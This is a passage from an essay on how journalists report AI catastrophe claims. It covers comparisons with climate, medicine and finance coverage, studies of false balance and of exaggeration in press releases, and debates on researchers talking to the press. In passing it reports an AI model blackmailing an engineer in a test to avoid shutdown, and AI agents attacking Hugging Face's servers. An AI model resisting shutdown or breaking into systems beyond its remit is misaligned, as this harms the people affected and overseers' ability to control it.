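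Anthropic's safety rating made the story easier to misreport. In the same release, the company placed the model at Level 3 on its four-point risk scale for the first time. Axios explained that this was largely because the model might help people make nuclear or biological weapons. A reporter who linked the two facts would have told readers that the model got this rating because of the blackmail.

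Axios and Fortune published their articles the day after the release. Their source was a long technical document from Anthropic, which had built the model and run the test, and the passage they covered described an affair, a threat and a model trying to avoid being shut down. Anthropic itself used the word "blackmail", which startled people who read the document directly, including Belshaw, who wrote *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read*. But Anthropic also stated the conditions of the test, so outlets that left them out can't blame the company for the omission.

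### Marketing, ideology, a campaign or real alarm?

Newsroom pressures help explain why a claim gets reported without its conditions. Critics disagree more about why catastrophe claims get so much attention.

Karl Bode, who writes about technology and the media, argues in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) that the press is repeating the industry's marketing. He thinks talk of doom makes software sound more capable than it is and makes it easier to pass laws that protect the companies. He also thinks it distracts people from the failure of American regulators and lets outlets chase clicks without challenging anyone powerful. His best evidence is how little proof journalists demanded. Coxon gave no evidence that software was about to kill everyone, but according to Bode the New York Times told listeners that Coxon's "rebellion" would "change everything". Kao's complaint about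 "big tech narratives" supports Bode's general point.

But a company can benefit from a warning it did not arrange, and the shares Coxon gave up count against the idea that he was advertising for Anthropic. Bode also misstates Coxon's claim. He writes that Coxon expected software to gain human-level awareness, but Coxon's widely quoted warnings were about what future systems could do, which would not require consciousness. Ten days earlier, in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) had accepted that people could use AI to develop bioweapons or dismantle an energy grid, and that the fear of automated hacking was "broadly authentic". That concession is significant because Coxon had described the attack on Hugging Face as a warning shot.

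In Freethink, Weiss-Blatt blames an organised campaign, tracing warnings about extinction to effective altruism and to the rationality movement, which grew up around the LessWrong forum and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings. She holds three wealthy funders, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. One group, the Future of Life Institute, received more than half a billion dollars from a cryptocurrency donation in 2021. Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to tell readers who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work.

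Readers should know who funds a source, and the "media splash" of 2012 shows that campaigners do plan publicity. But existential risk appeared in only about 7% of articles about AI harm in 27 countries, so if the money was meant to fill the news with stories about extinction, it bought rather little. Reporters can use a source's funding to decide where to look for bias, but not to decide whether the source is right.

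Weiss-Blatt and Bode also assume opposite motives behind catastrophe claims. She describes campaigners who want to stop the companies' work, while he describes companies that stir up fear for their own benefit. Both could be happening, but the same article is poor evidence for both theories at once. A remark quoted by Weiss-Blatt might connect them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, claimed that its ideas had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, some executives who warn of catastrophe may believe their own warnings.

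Émile Torres goes further and argues that the people building superintelligence and many of those warning about it belong to the same movement, which Torres was part of from 2009 to 2019. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) calls it TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres says that its followers founded the AI companies to create a posthuman civilisation that would spread across the universe, and that most journalists don't know this.

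Torres's strongest evidence is the term "existential risk," which Bostrom introduced in 2002. Torres says it covers anything that would prevent the posthuman future, so a reporter who uses it to mean extinction may misunderstand what a source fears losing. Torres's summary of Bostrom is hostile, but the term does cover more than extinction, and reporters could easily ask sources which outcome they mean and what future they hope for.

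But the origin of an idea doesn't show whether it is true. An engineer's hope of uploading her mind to a computer has no bearing on whether her model will follow instructions. The label also groups people who want to build superintelligence with Nate Soares, who expects it to kill everyone. Torres makes a catastrophe claim too, that superintelligence "aligned" with the TESCREAL worldview would probably lead to human extinction. A reporter who quoted that claim would have to ask what supports it, as with Coxon's.

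The remaining explanation is that reporters are passing on real alarm among experts, and took too long to do it. Hinton, the leaders of two safety teams at Anthropic and many of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues are serious sources. Many of the people who gave O'Connell such warnings while he was researching his book already worked in AI, but he found the warnings fascinating and "didn’t buy it".

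Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, replies that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Prospect, objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. As Prospect describes it, they are credulous toward people in the industry and ignore critics or put them in the "sceptics box".

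Ball has a point, because building a system doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on the world. But a reporter who discounted everyone in the industry would lose most of the sources who have worked with unreleased models. It would be better to ask them what they have seen, quote them, and get responses from researchers with no stake in the company.

The complaint that coverage came late is only partly fair. Extinction warnings had made headlines since 2012, but journalists were slower to report on the evidence, as NPR's AI team found with the attack on Hugging Face.

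## How do press incentives for AI differ from those in medicine, climate and finance?

Clicks, deadlines and secretive sources put pressure on reporters in every field. The fields differ more in what happens after an exaggerated story appears. Editors mostly learn about mistakes when somebody objects, so they tend to hear only about the errors that somebody has a reason to challenge.

| | Medicine | Climate | Finance | AI catastrophe |
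|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is hurt by an error? | Patients who take or refuse a treatment | The public, slowly | Investors and the company | The public, but nobody identifiable |
| Who has a reason to complain? | Doctors, patient groups, drug makers | Scientists, campaigners, energy companies | The company and its shareholders | Misquoted researchers; companies, if the story is about their products |
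| How soon can anyone check a claim? | Months or years | Years or decades | Minutes to months | Weeks for an incident; no useful date for extinction |
| Does a recognised body state the consensus? | Yes, drug regulators and medical bodies | Yes, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Not on forecasts, but auditors check accounts | Partly, the *International AI Safety Report* |
| Does the subject gain from exaggeration? | Yes, if it exaggerates benefits | Energy companies gain from exaggerated doubt | Yes, if it exaggerates prospects | Possibly, even if the story is frightening |
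| Which law or code applies? | Drug advertising law, suicide-reporting guidelines, accuracy codes | Accuracy codes | Securities law, rules on reporters' shareholdings, accuracy codes | Accuracy codes, and securities law for listed companies |

### Who would complain?

Finance is the field where it is clearest who will complain about a reporting error. In September 2008 an old report of United Airlines' 2002 bankruptcy resurfaced online as if it were new. The airline's shares lost about three quarters of their value within minutes, then recovered most of it the same day after the company denied the story. Investors who had sold knew what the mistake had cost them, and the airline had a strong reason to get it corrected.

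People hurt by a medical story are harder to identify. British researchers estimated from doctors' records that more than 200,000 patients stopped taking statins, which lower cholesterol, after the media covered a dispute about side effects in 2013 and 2014. Some of those patients may have had heart attacks as a result, but none could prove that a newspaper had caused theirs. Doctors and drug makers have reasons to complain on patients' behalf.

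An exaggerated story about extinction may frighten readers or influence how they vote, but nobody can trace a specific loss to it. When Ynetnews reported that Claude had tried to blackmail its creators, the intended victim was a fictional engineer. Misrepresented sources don't always object. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute listed CNET's article about a "sociopathic supercomputer" as sample coverage of its letter.

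Small errors can therefore pass unnoticed. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reported that industry leaders supported a slowdown in October, after an Anthropic employee gave a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans. The leaders had supported it in September, and the employee, Hubinger, had said "more than" 10%. If a reporter got the month and the main figure wrong in a story about a company's profits, the company would probably call the same day. Hubinger has little reason to ask for a correction, and hardly anyone else has any.

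Climate stories also lack an identifiable victim, yet people complain about them, sometimes to press regulators. Climate scientists can cite a large published literature, and energy companies and campaigners have enough at stake to pay people to monitor the coverage. AI coverage has persistent critics too, such as Weiss-Blatt and Bode, but an editor can treat their objections to a forecast as one more opinion, because no document settles who is right.

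Anthropic's Nasdaq listing on November 19, 2026 gave the company new reasons to complain, because it now has outside shareholders, and its chief executive and six other founders hold stakes worth nearly $150 billion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) called it the first publicly traded frontier AI company, which is true only if companies with other large businesses, such as Google's parent company and Meta, are excluded.

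If a newspaper falsely reported that Claude had broken into a bank, Anthropic's share price might fall, and the company would have a strong reason to demand a correction. A report that AI could kill everyone by 2030 would probably affect the price less, because Anthropic has already warned investors of existential risks. Being publicly listed therefore gives Anthropic a reason to object to false stories about incidents and products, but little reason to object to exaggerated forecasts.

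The Editors' Code, which most large British newspapers follow, has specific rules for financial journalism, but they cover conflicts of interest and not exaggeration. Journalists may not profit from financial information before it is published, and they must tell their editor before they write about shares in which they have a significant interest. The disclosure rule now applies to a reporter who owns Anthropic shares. A reader complaining about a dubious extinction headline would have to rely on the code's general clause on accuracy.

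### What can a reporter check?

In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei responded to accusations of "safety theater" by saying that some of Anthropic's claims "can be verified now" and that others would depend on the future. Reporters can find out what a model did in a test, or read what outside investigators concluded about the attack on Hugging Face. Those stories mostly report what has already happened rather than predict what will.

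Reporters can also check some of his forecasts, although not by the next edition. He told CBS News that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment sharply within five years, and governments publish employment figures every month. His warning about a swarm of agents covers a shorter period, six to twelve months according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, which ends in September 2027. But he said only that AI *could* be capable of taking over the internet by then, so the absence of a takeover wouldn't necessarily prove him wrong. Reporters would need to ask what AI systems had managed in tests.

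Climate scientists can compare projections from decades ago with the temperatures that followed, and editors can use that record to judge new projections, including those for 2100 that today's reporters won't live to check. Forecasters of human extinction can't build a record of correct predictions, because no one would survive to confirm them. Reporters can only examine the steps that would have to come earlier, such as AI systems improving themselves without human help.

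### Does fear pay?

A drug company would not want newspapers to report that its new pill might kill everyone, but critics such as Bode think AI companies can benefit from such warnings about their products. Serazio (2026) agrees in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can double as advertising, and the technology critic Marx (2026) says in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI agents impress potential investors. Mint's *AI doomsaying* links the argument to the companies' share sales, saying that AI companies have too few business successes to show investors, so they need frightening stories to convey what the technology can do.

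Anthropic's share sale offers a partial test. The company filed its prospectus in October, and 93 of the 335 pages described risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Mint. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also wrote that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation. Investors still bought 980 million shares at $83 each, a higher price than the company had first expected. The shares closed the first day 17% higher, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), although the main American share indexes were at seven-month lows.

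The sale went ahead despite the warnings, but that doesn't mean the warnings attracted investors. An analyst quoted by The Korea Times thought some buyers didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. Warnings in a prospectus are also weak evidence that a company is using fear to boast. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers have good reason to include everything. Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that such filings commonly contain long lists of risks.

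The founders' letter to investors in the same document is better evidence for the critics. The founders wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good" and presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the danger. This resembles what critics were already alleging when CJR summed up the debate in 2023, that industry leaders exaggerated the threat to seem both all-powerful and responsible. The founders may still mean what they wrote, since a sincere warning can also be good for business.

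But fear can also hurt AI companies. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to stricter regulation. OpenAI held back its latest model that autumn because of safety concerns, and a company that only wanted to look dangerous would have had no reason to do that.

A week before the listing, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to stop them developing or releasing new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups based their case partly on the companies' own alarming statements. According to CBS News, these included Sam Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes. If such remarks were only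 advertising, they now carry more legal risk than advertising usually does.

California's unfair competition law lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property, and nobody can claim to have lost either through an extinction that hasn't happened. To meet this requirement, the groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work because of the companies' models.

Whether a company gains from fear of AI probably depends on what people are afraid of. Fear of a future superintelligence makes its builders look powerful and lets them present themselves as the people to prevent the disaster. But when people fear a product that has just broken into another company's servers, its maker may lose customers and face legal claims. OpenAI had far more to lose from the Hugging Face attack than from the extinction warnings, though the Mint commentary treats both as the same kind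 of publicity.

### False balance in climate news

For years, climate reporters made the mistake of false balance, which looks fair but gives opposed views equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion does not support them equally. A reporter who lacks the time or knowledge to check a scientific claim can quote someone who makes it and someone who denies it. Both sides then have less reason to complain, and the reporter doesn't have to decide who is right.

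Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, measured how often this happened in four American newspapers: the Los Angeles Times, the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and the New York Times. They found 3,543 news stories about global warming published between 1988 and 2002, and coded a sample of 636. They recorded whether each story presented humans as contributing to the warming, and what it said about how governments should respond.

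Of the 340 stories relevant to the first question, 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to the views that humans were contributing to warming and that natural changes could explain all of it. Another 35.29% included both views but emphasised the human contribution, the approach Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. The rest either presented only the human contribution (5.88%) or mainly cast doubt on it (6.18%). The roughly 179 balanced stories made up only about 28% of the full sample, though people often cite the study as if half of all climate stories were falsely balanced.

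In 1988 and 1989, most coverage emphasised the human contribution to warming. Balanced stories became common from 1990, as the issue grew more political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources. Industry groups also worked to sustain doubt. In a plan leaked in 1998, opponents of climate policy proposed a $600,000 media budget and said they would judge success partly by the percentage of news articles that questioned climate science.

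Boykoff and Boykoff also found that 78.20% of 367 relevant stories gave balanced coverage to what governments should do, from voluntary measures to urgent, compulsory ones. They called this a bias too, because they believed scientists agreed that immediate, compulsory action was necessary. Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that reporters misrepresented the science but objects that the study confuses what the science says with what people should do about it. That objection is right, because scientists can establish that emissions warm the planet, but choosing between a tax and a voluntary scheme also involves costs, fairness and politics. Newspapers should report several views on those questions.

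Later coverage of climate science was much more accurate. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) analysed 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers (counting paired daily and Sunday papers as one) from Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 articles that took a discernible position on the causes of climate change, 90% represented the scientific consensus accurately, 150 (5.6%) were falsely balanced, and 113 (4.2%) rejected or minimised the human role.

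The fall from 53% to under 6% exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because the samples differ. The later study left out the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal, included letters and opinion pieces, and took about a fifth of its relevant articles from the Guardian and its Sunday sister paper, the Observer. But the New York Times and the Washington Post were in both studies, and in the later one more than 90% of their articles were accurate.

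Accuracy improved unevenly, falling to 82% in 2010, after hackers released climate scientists' emails, and reaching 96% in 2015, the year of the Paris climate agreement. Three conservative titles were markedly less accurate than average. Canada's National Post and Australia's Daily Telegraph scored 71%, and Britain's Daily Mail scored 73% (the Telegraph and Mail figures include their Sunday papers). McAllister and colleagues also cite a study by Wetts, which found that three American newspapers gave press releases against climate action about twice as much coverage as those in favour.

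Researchers kept citing the 2004 study as evidence of a current problem long after the newspapers had changed, and anyone who relies on old studies of AI coverage risks the same mistake. McAllister told the podcast Planet Critical that newspapers now get the science right but give sceptics and advocates of delay too much space in stories about solutions. Reporters should check what these sources say a policy would cost or achieve, since some of their claims may be false. But giving space to a policy's opponents isn't false balance just because climate scientists support the policy.

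### Does the lesson apply when experts disagree?

Boykoff and Boykoff could judge newspapers' climate coverage against the findings of the IPCC, which assesses the published research and has governments approve its summaries line by line. The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and advised by experts nominated by about 30 governments. Reporters can use it to check what researchers have established about current systems. It also describes the disagreement over how likely we are to lose control of AI, but doesn't resolve it.

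The Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times also cites a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and Stanford University's AI Index as evidence that experts have reached no consensus on extinction. John Mecklin edits the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose Doomsday Clock symbolises how close humanity is to catastrophe. He told CJR in 2023 that scientists and policy experts differed significantly on whether machine superintelligence would ever exist.

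Quoting both a worried researcher and a doubtful one is therefore not false balance, because leaving out either would misrepresent the field. But reporters can still apply the distinction Inkstain made for climate, between questions on which experts agree and questions on which they don't. OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face, so a story that gave equal space to someone who denied it would be falsely balanced. Experts still disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction. Whether governments should slow AI development is partly a question of values, so even complete agreement about the risk would not answer it.

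Giving two views equal space can also misrepresent a disagreement that has more than two sides. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo published essays "from each side of this contentious issue" by Nate Soares, who expects extinction, and Marx, who thinks the companies' harm to the environment is the greater threat. Many researchers would agree with neither. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Someone who puts it at 10% thinks humanity will probably survive but still considers the danger enormous.

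Prospect argues that AI's promoters and those who predict doom both describe the technology as powerful, so a debate between them leaves out people who doubt that power. A programme that pits an optimistic executive against a frightened one has this problem, which Zeteo avoided by choosing Marx.

Reporters covering AI can't judge sources by their funding as easily as reporters covering climate could. Energy companies paid to spread doubt about climate change, so a reporter had good reason to distrust a sceptic they funded. In AI, people with a financial interest in the industry provide both the alarm and the reassurance. Amodei warns of catastrophe, while Jensen Huang called predictions of armageddon irresponsible when he was running Nvidia.

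Expert opinion can also change while reporters keep their old habits. In 1990 the IPCC wrote that the warming observed so far could be largely natural. It first found a "discernible" human influence in its next major report, in 1995. A story that gave natural causes equal space was therefore easier to defend in 1990 than in 2002, although Boykoff and Boykoff coded both the same way. AI reporters who give each side a fair share of space today will have to keep checking whether experts still disagree.

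## What can researchers and companies do before a story is written?

Reporters can keep the conditions on a catastrophe claim only if the source supplies them, and sometimes even that isn't enough. In 2014 the Guardian was preparing a feature on the founders of the Cambridge centre for existential risk and asked the centre for catastrophic scenarios. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked there, wrote the text and showed it to colleagues before sending it. He hedged it heavily, noting for example that scientists opposed adopting geoengineering without in-depth study. He also asked the newspaper to make clear that these were worst cases worth studying, not likely events. He explained that society shouldn't accept a 1% chance of catastrophe, just as airline passengers wouldn't accept a 1% chance of a crash.

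The reporter was conscientious and had asked for background reading, but the newspaper left out many of the qualifiers. When the reporter was struggling to see why people couldn't simply outsmart a superintelligence, Ó hÉigeartaigh briefly mentioned Bostrom's paperclip machine as a toy example. He hadn't written it down, but the headline of The Guardian's article, *The scientific A-Team saving the world* (2014), ended with the words "the paperclip apocalypse". Posting on LessWrong as sean o h, he worried about how silly the paperclips looked there.

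Other people on the forum liked the article more than he did, and one called it by far the least sensational coverage they had seen from an outsider. Friends of his who didn't know the subject also came away with a better impression than he had expected. Sources notice missing qualifiers, so they may judge an article more harshly than its readers do.

### Put the condition inside the sentence

Ó hÉigeartaigh had put some of his caution in separate sentences, which an editor can delete without damaging the rest. Hubinger had the same problem in 2026, when he gave his estimate of more than 10% in one post and explained in another that he wasn't worried about current models. Here are two invented quotations that express roughly what he meant:

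- **Loose:** "There's a more than 10% chance that AI kills us all in the next decade. Today's models aren't what worries me."
- **Careful:** "My own guess is a more than 10% chance that a future superintelligence kills everyone within ten years."

A reporter can quote the first sentence of the loose version accurately and still mislead readers. In the careful version, "my own guess" makes clear that the claim is the speaker's judgment, and "a future superintelligence" excludes today's chatbots. A headline writer may still reduce it to "10% chance AI kills everyone", but anyone who quotes the whole sentence will include its conditions. The speaker would need a second sentence to explain the basis for the guess, and that sentence might be cut.

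The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism (EA) movement, advises people to choose one to three points before an interview, practise quotable ways to make them, and refer questions outside their expertise to somebody else. A reader of the advice added that sources should never deny an accusation in the accuser's words. If someone says "People sometimes think EA is a cult, but it's not", the reporter will probably print it, and readers will conclude that EA is nearly a cult. A critical article about EA later quoted this advice, which made the movement's members look evasive.

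### What happens when a press release is more careful

The best evidence on whether careful wording survives in news coverage comes from health news. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the research papers behind them, and 668 resulting news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice that went further than the paper's, claims that one thing causes another when the study found only a correlation, and conclusions about humans from research on animals, cells or simulations.

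| Type of exaggeration | Releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release did not | Exaggerated releases that got coverage | Other releases that got coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 59% | 52% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% | 57% | 50% |
| Conclusions about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% | 50% | 43% |

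Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was therefore already in the press release. Scientists usually approve these releases, so Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists mostly responsible. They compared each claim only with the paper, which may itself contain exaggeration, so the true rates could be higher. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) examined releases from scientific journals and found that news resembled those too.

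Press officers may fear that nobody will cover a restrained release. The 2014 study found no statistically significant penalty for restraint, but it did not rule one out. In all three categories, exaggerated releases were about seven percentage points more likely to get coverage, and with samples this small the real advantage could be 20 points or zero. Releases with a caveat about cause and effect were covered more often than those without one (69% versus 51%), possibly because press officers took more care over studies they expected to attract attention.

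The 2014 study also can't show that the releases caused the exaggeration, since some papers may be easy for both press officers and reporters to exaggerate. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a randomised trial with nine British press offices, which sent the researchers their releases shortly before issuing them. The trial covered 312 releases and 2,257 resulting news stories.

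The researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. In one group, they suggested changes to make the headline and main claim match the evidence, such as writing that wine "may" increase the risk of cancer when the study was observational. In another, they suggested adding an explicit statement about whether the study could establish cause and effect. A third group received both suggestions. In the control group, they only replaced an unimportant word with a synonym, such as "beverage" with "drink". The press offices could reject any suggestion.

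The suggestions made little difference when Adams and colleagues compared the groups as assigned. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had suggested changes to the claims, and in 52% when they had not. That was the only significant improvement in the news, and it came mainly from the group that received both suggestions. The main claims in the stories matched the evidence at almost the same rate in both cases (62% and 60%). Statements about cause and effect appeared in 15% of stories when the researchers had suggested one and in 10% when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. The suggestions did not significantly affect the share of releases that got coverage.

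The result was weak partly because the groups ended up with similar releases. Many press officers were already writing cautiously, and others rejected the suggestions. In the groups that had received suggestions about the main claims, 91% of those claims matched the evidence after the changes, compared with 82% in the other groups.

The differences were much larger when the researchers compared releases by their final wording instead of by random group. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did, and 32% when it did not. A statement about cause and effect appeared in 20% of stories when the release contained one, and in under 1% when it did not. These comparisons are correlational, like those of 2014, although reporters are unlikely to have added such statements on their own.

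The trial also offers some support for putting the condition in the same sentence as the claim rather than in a separate caveat. For observational studies, 64% of stories made a cautious main claim when the release did, but only about 20% included a separate caveat when the release had one. The comparison is rough, because 34% of stories made a cautious main claim even when the release did not.

Press offices seem able to change. In 2014 and 2015, before the trial, fewer than 10% of their releases about observational studies contained an explicit caveat about cause and effect. The share was over 30% in drafts written for the trial, before the researchers had suggested anything. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar improvement after the 2014 study appeared, but the timing alone can't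 show that the study caused it.

An AI company's test report is the closest equivalent to these releases. In 2025 Anthropic described the conditions of its blackmail test accurately but titled the passage "Opportunistic blackmail", and many headline writers left out that it was a test. The company could have put "in a fictional scenario" in the title and in the same sentence as the 84% figure. The health studies suggest that this would have improved some of the headlines without reducing coverage much. They are less useful to a researcher who fears extinction, because there is no paper against which to judge whether that researcher is exaggerating. They also don't apply to a resignation posted on X, which reaches millions of people without going through a press officer.

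### Choosing reporters and helping them

Specialist reporters need less explanation, and a source can read their earlier work before agreeing to talk. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute kept a list of "safe hands" journalists for a couple of years, and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this made coverage of the institute better and more consistent. He also admitted that years of talking to well-informed reporters had left him unprepared for one who was new to the subject. A company that used such a list to avoid critical reporters would get friendlier coverage, which might not be more accurate.

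Companies could give several specialist reporters a long report a few days before its release, under an embargo (an agreement not to publish before a set time), and let them question the engineers and an outside evaluator. Reporters would then have more than a day to read something like Anthropic's 120-page document on Claude Opus 4. Embargoes suit planned releases better than security incidents, which customers may need to protect themselves from immediately.

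A journalist who replied to *EA will likely get more attention soon*, a post by staff at CEA and two other organisations, asked sources to be "a guide not a gatekeeper". The journalist argued that so much about effective altruism was already online that a hurried reporter could get only a fleeting impression of it, and a bad reporter could pick out whatever suited the story. Sources could help most by supplying context and history. For a catastrophe claim, that could include the names of researchers who disagree. A worried researcher who refers a reporter to two serious sceptics loses some control over the story, but the reporter is then less likely to settle for whoever responds first.

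The same journalist recommended meeting in person or by video, because written answers produce flat quotations and are easier to ignore. Someone who replied to CEA instead recommended emailing a single sentence, so that the reporter must either print the intended message or leave it out. Email is safer for a source with one point to make, but it wouldn't have helped the Guardian's reporter, who needed somebody to explain why a machine with a harmless goal could be dangerous.

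Sources can also record the interview themselves, after checking whether local law requires the reporter's consent. Some ask in advance for permission to publish the recording. A reporter can still choose the most dramatic ten seconds, but one who knows that readers may hear the rest has a reason to quote fairly. The recording also settles what the source said if someone complains after publication.

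Headlines are harder to influence. One writer on LessWrong gives quotations only to reporters who take responsibility for their headlines. He had tried this twice, and one reporter agreed while the other refused. Many reporters can't make that promise, because editors control much of what happens to an article after the reporter files it. Sources who demand to approve every quotation also ask for too much, because a company could then remove whatever embarrassed it. An offer to check the technical passages is easier to accept. Journalists tend to hurry through these, and errors there can survive because few readers notice them.

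### The Science Media Centre

Britain's Science Media Centre does much of this work for scientists as a group. It opened in London in 2002, after bitter public arguments over genetically modified food and the MMR vaccine. When a science story breaks, it sends journalists comments from several experts, often within hours. It also holds briefings where specialist reporters can question researchers together, sometimes before a paper comes out. In 2012 it published ten guidelines for reporting science and health.

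The model suits newsrooms without specialists. A general reporter with two hours to cover a frightening claim can quote somebody who understands it, and a scientist who would never phone a newspaper only has to write a paragraph. But some science journalists complain that reporters given ready-made quotations stop looking for their own sources, and that rival outlets print the same comments. Others object that the centre takes money from companies as well as universities and research funders, and that it tends to defend established science instead of helping reporters question it. The centre limits how much each donor can give, but that doesn't address the complaint that reporters rely too much on its quotations.

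A similar centre for AI would have more trouble choosing its experts. Immunologists mostly agree about vaccine safety, so it matters little which ones the centre asks. Because AI researchers disagree about extinction, the staff's choice of experts could make the risk seem alarming or remote, and reporters might mistake those experts' views for the opinion of the field. The centre could reduce the problem by always including researchers who disagree and by publishing each expert's employer, funding and shareholdings. The centre would be more useful for incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, where reporters need someone to explain what happened.

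### Should researchers talk to reporters at all?

Many people in the AI safety and effective altruism communities have concluded that giving interviews is a mistake. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) doesn't go that far, but it calls them "very risky" for anyone without training and practice. It compares an interview to a talk on stage that will be recorded and archived indefinitely. It also warns people not to rely on "off the record", because journalists understand it differently and it doesn't cover anything already said.

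Arepo (2022) made four objections to this caution in *Revisiting EA's media policy*. CEA had offered no data to support it, only general anecdotes. When supporters stay silent, a larger share of the coverage comes from opponents. The policy also assumes that ideas must reach the public unchanged, although public criticism might improve them. And it concentrates attention on a few approved spokespeople, so the whole movement suffers if one of them is disgraced. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange had collapsed the month before, was one of the few people the movement had encouraged to speak to the press.

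Arepo also described how people involved with a hotel for effective altruists in Blackpool dealt with a reporter from The Economist who wanted to write about it. On a friend's advice, they asked him not to come, then turned him away when he came anyway. He wrote that none of the residents was keen to talk and ended his article with a neighbouring hotelier's complaint about the noise, though nobody knows what he would have written if they had let him in. The friend later disputed parts of Arepo's account. She said she had relied mostly on her own experience with journalists, and that publicity might have brought the hotel a crowd of freeloaders.

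Oliver Habryka of LessWrong replied to Arepo that "don't talk to journalists" was a healthy norm, like advice not to smoke. He wrote that almost everyone he knew who had given interviews about the community had regretted it, because reporters twisted their words. Others replied that their interviews had gone well. One remembered a survey in which about 20% of people said journalists had described them accurately, 60% reported minor errors and 20% major ones, but he couldn't find it. Habryka accepted that he might have heard more about the bad cases.

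Another reader suggested, partly as a joke, that effective altruists should flip a coin before accepting each interview and compare the resulting articles. Without such a test, people who regret an interview can't tell whether the article would have been better if they had declined. Reporters usually write the story either way, as CNET and BBC News did with the open letter of 2015.

CEA staff came to accept part of the criticism. In *EA will likely get more attention soon*, they and colleagues from two other organisations wrote that avoiding the press may have made sense for each group, but had made the movement miss opportunities to explain its work and left people confused about what the movement was.

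In 2025 a journalist who covers AI urged people in the field to talk to reporters, because one quotation can change what an article is about. The journalist's example was a CNN story about a suicide linked to ChatGPT, in which an anonymous former OpenAI employee connected the death to wider concerns about safety. A reporter might have missed that connection, or lacked the authority to make it without a source. If safety researchers refuse to talk, reporters will still call the companies' press officers. The journalist also advised employees who might one day become whistleblowers to practise on less important stories first.

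This argument works only if most quotations come out roughly right. One commenter replied by asking whether it would be lying to type only true statements into a program that posted the opposite. Another objected that journalists select from what their sources say but don't reverse it. The journalist then proposed a closer comparison, a program that reverses one statement in ten, and argued that the nine accurate statements could outweigh the error. That depends on which statement is wrong. Nine accurate statements may not make up for an error that removes the condition from a forecast of extinction. An influential quotation may also be uninformative. A source who turns every story about chatbots towards extinction may leave readers with a less accurate idea of what happened.

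Some campaigners care even less about precision. In April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the AI safety movement should seek as much coverage as it could get, even at some cost to clarity. The contributor reasoned that most people knew nothing about the subject, so they wouldn't notice a technical mistake and would remember only that AI might kill everyone. The contributor also argued that one bad interview would do little harm because stories disappear within days, and that people tend to believe what they hear repeatedly.

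Critics replied that even a simple message can be harmful if listeners remember that AI is powerful but forget that it is dangerous. They argued that this would encourage companies and governments to race to build it. One critic pointed out that people worried about AI safety had founded OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

The case for repeating warnings often was stronger in 2023 than it is now. By September 2026, about seven in ten Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so another vague warning would tell them little. Repetition can also lead people to believe false claims, so its power to persuade doesn't justify a warning. Researchers who want the public to understand the evidence shouldn't accept that risk, even if a campaigner might.

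### Is it like *The Terminator*?

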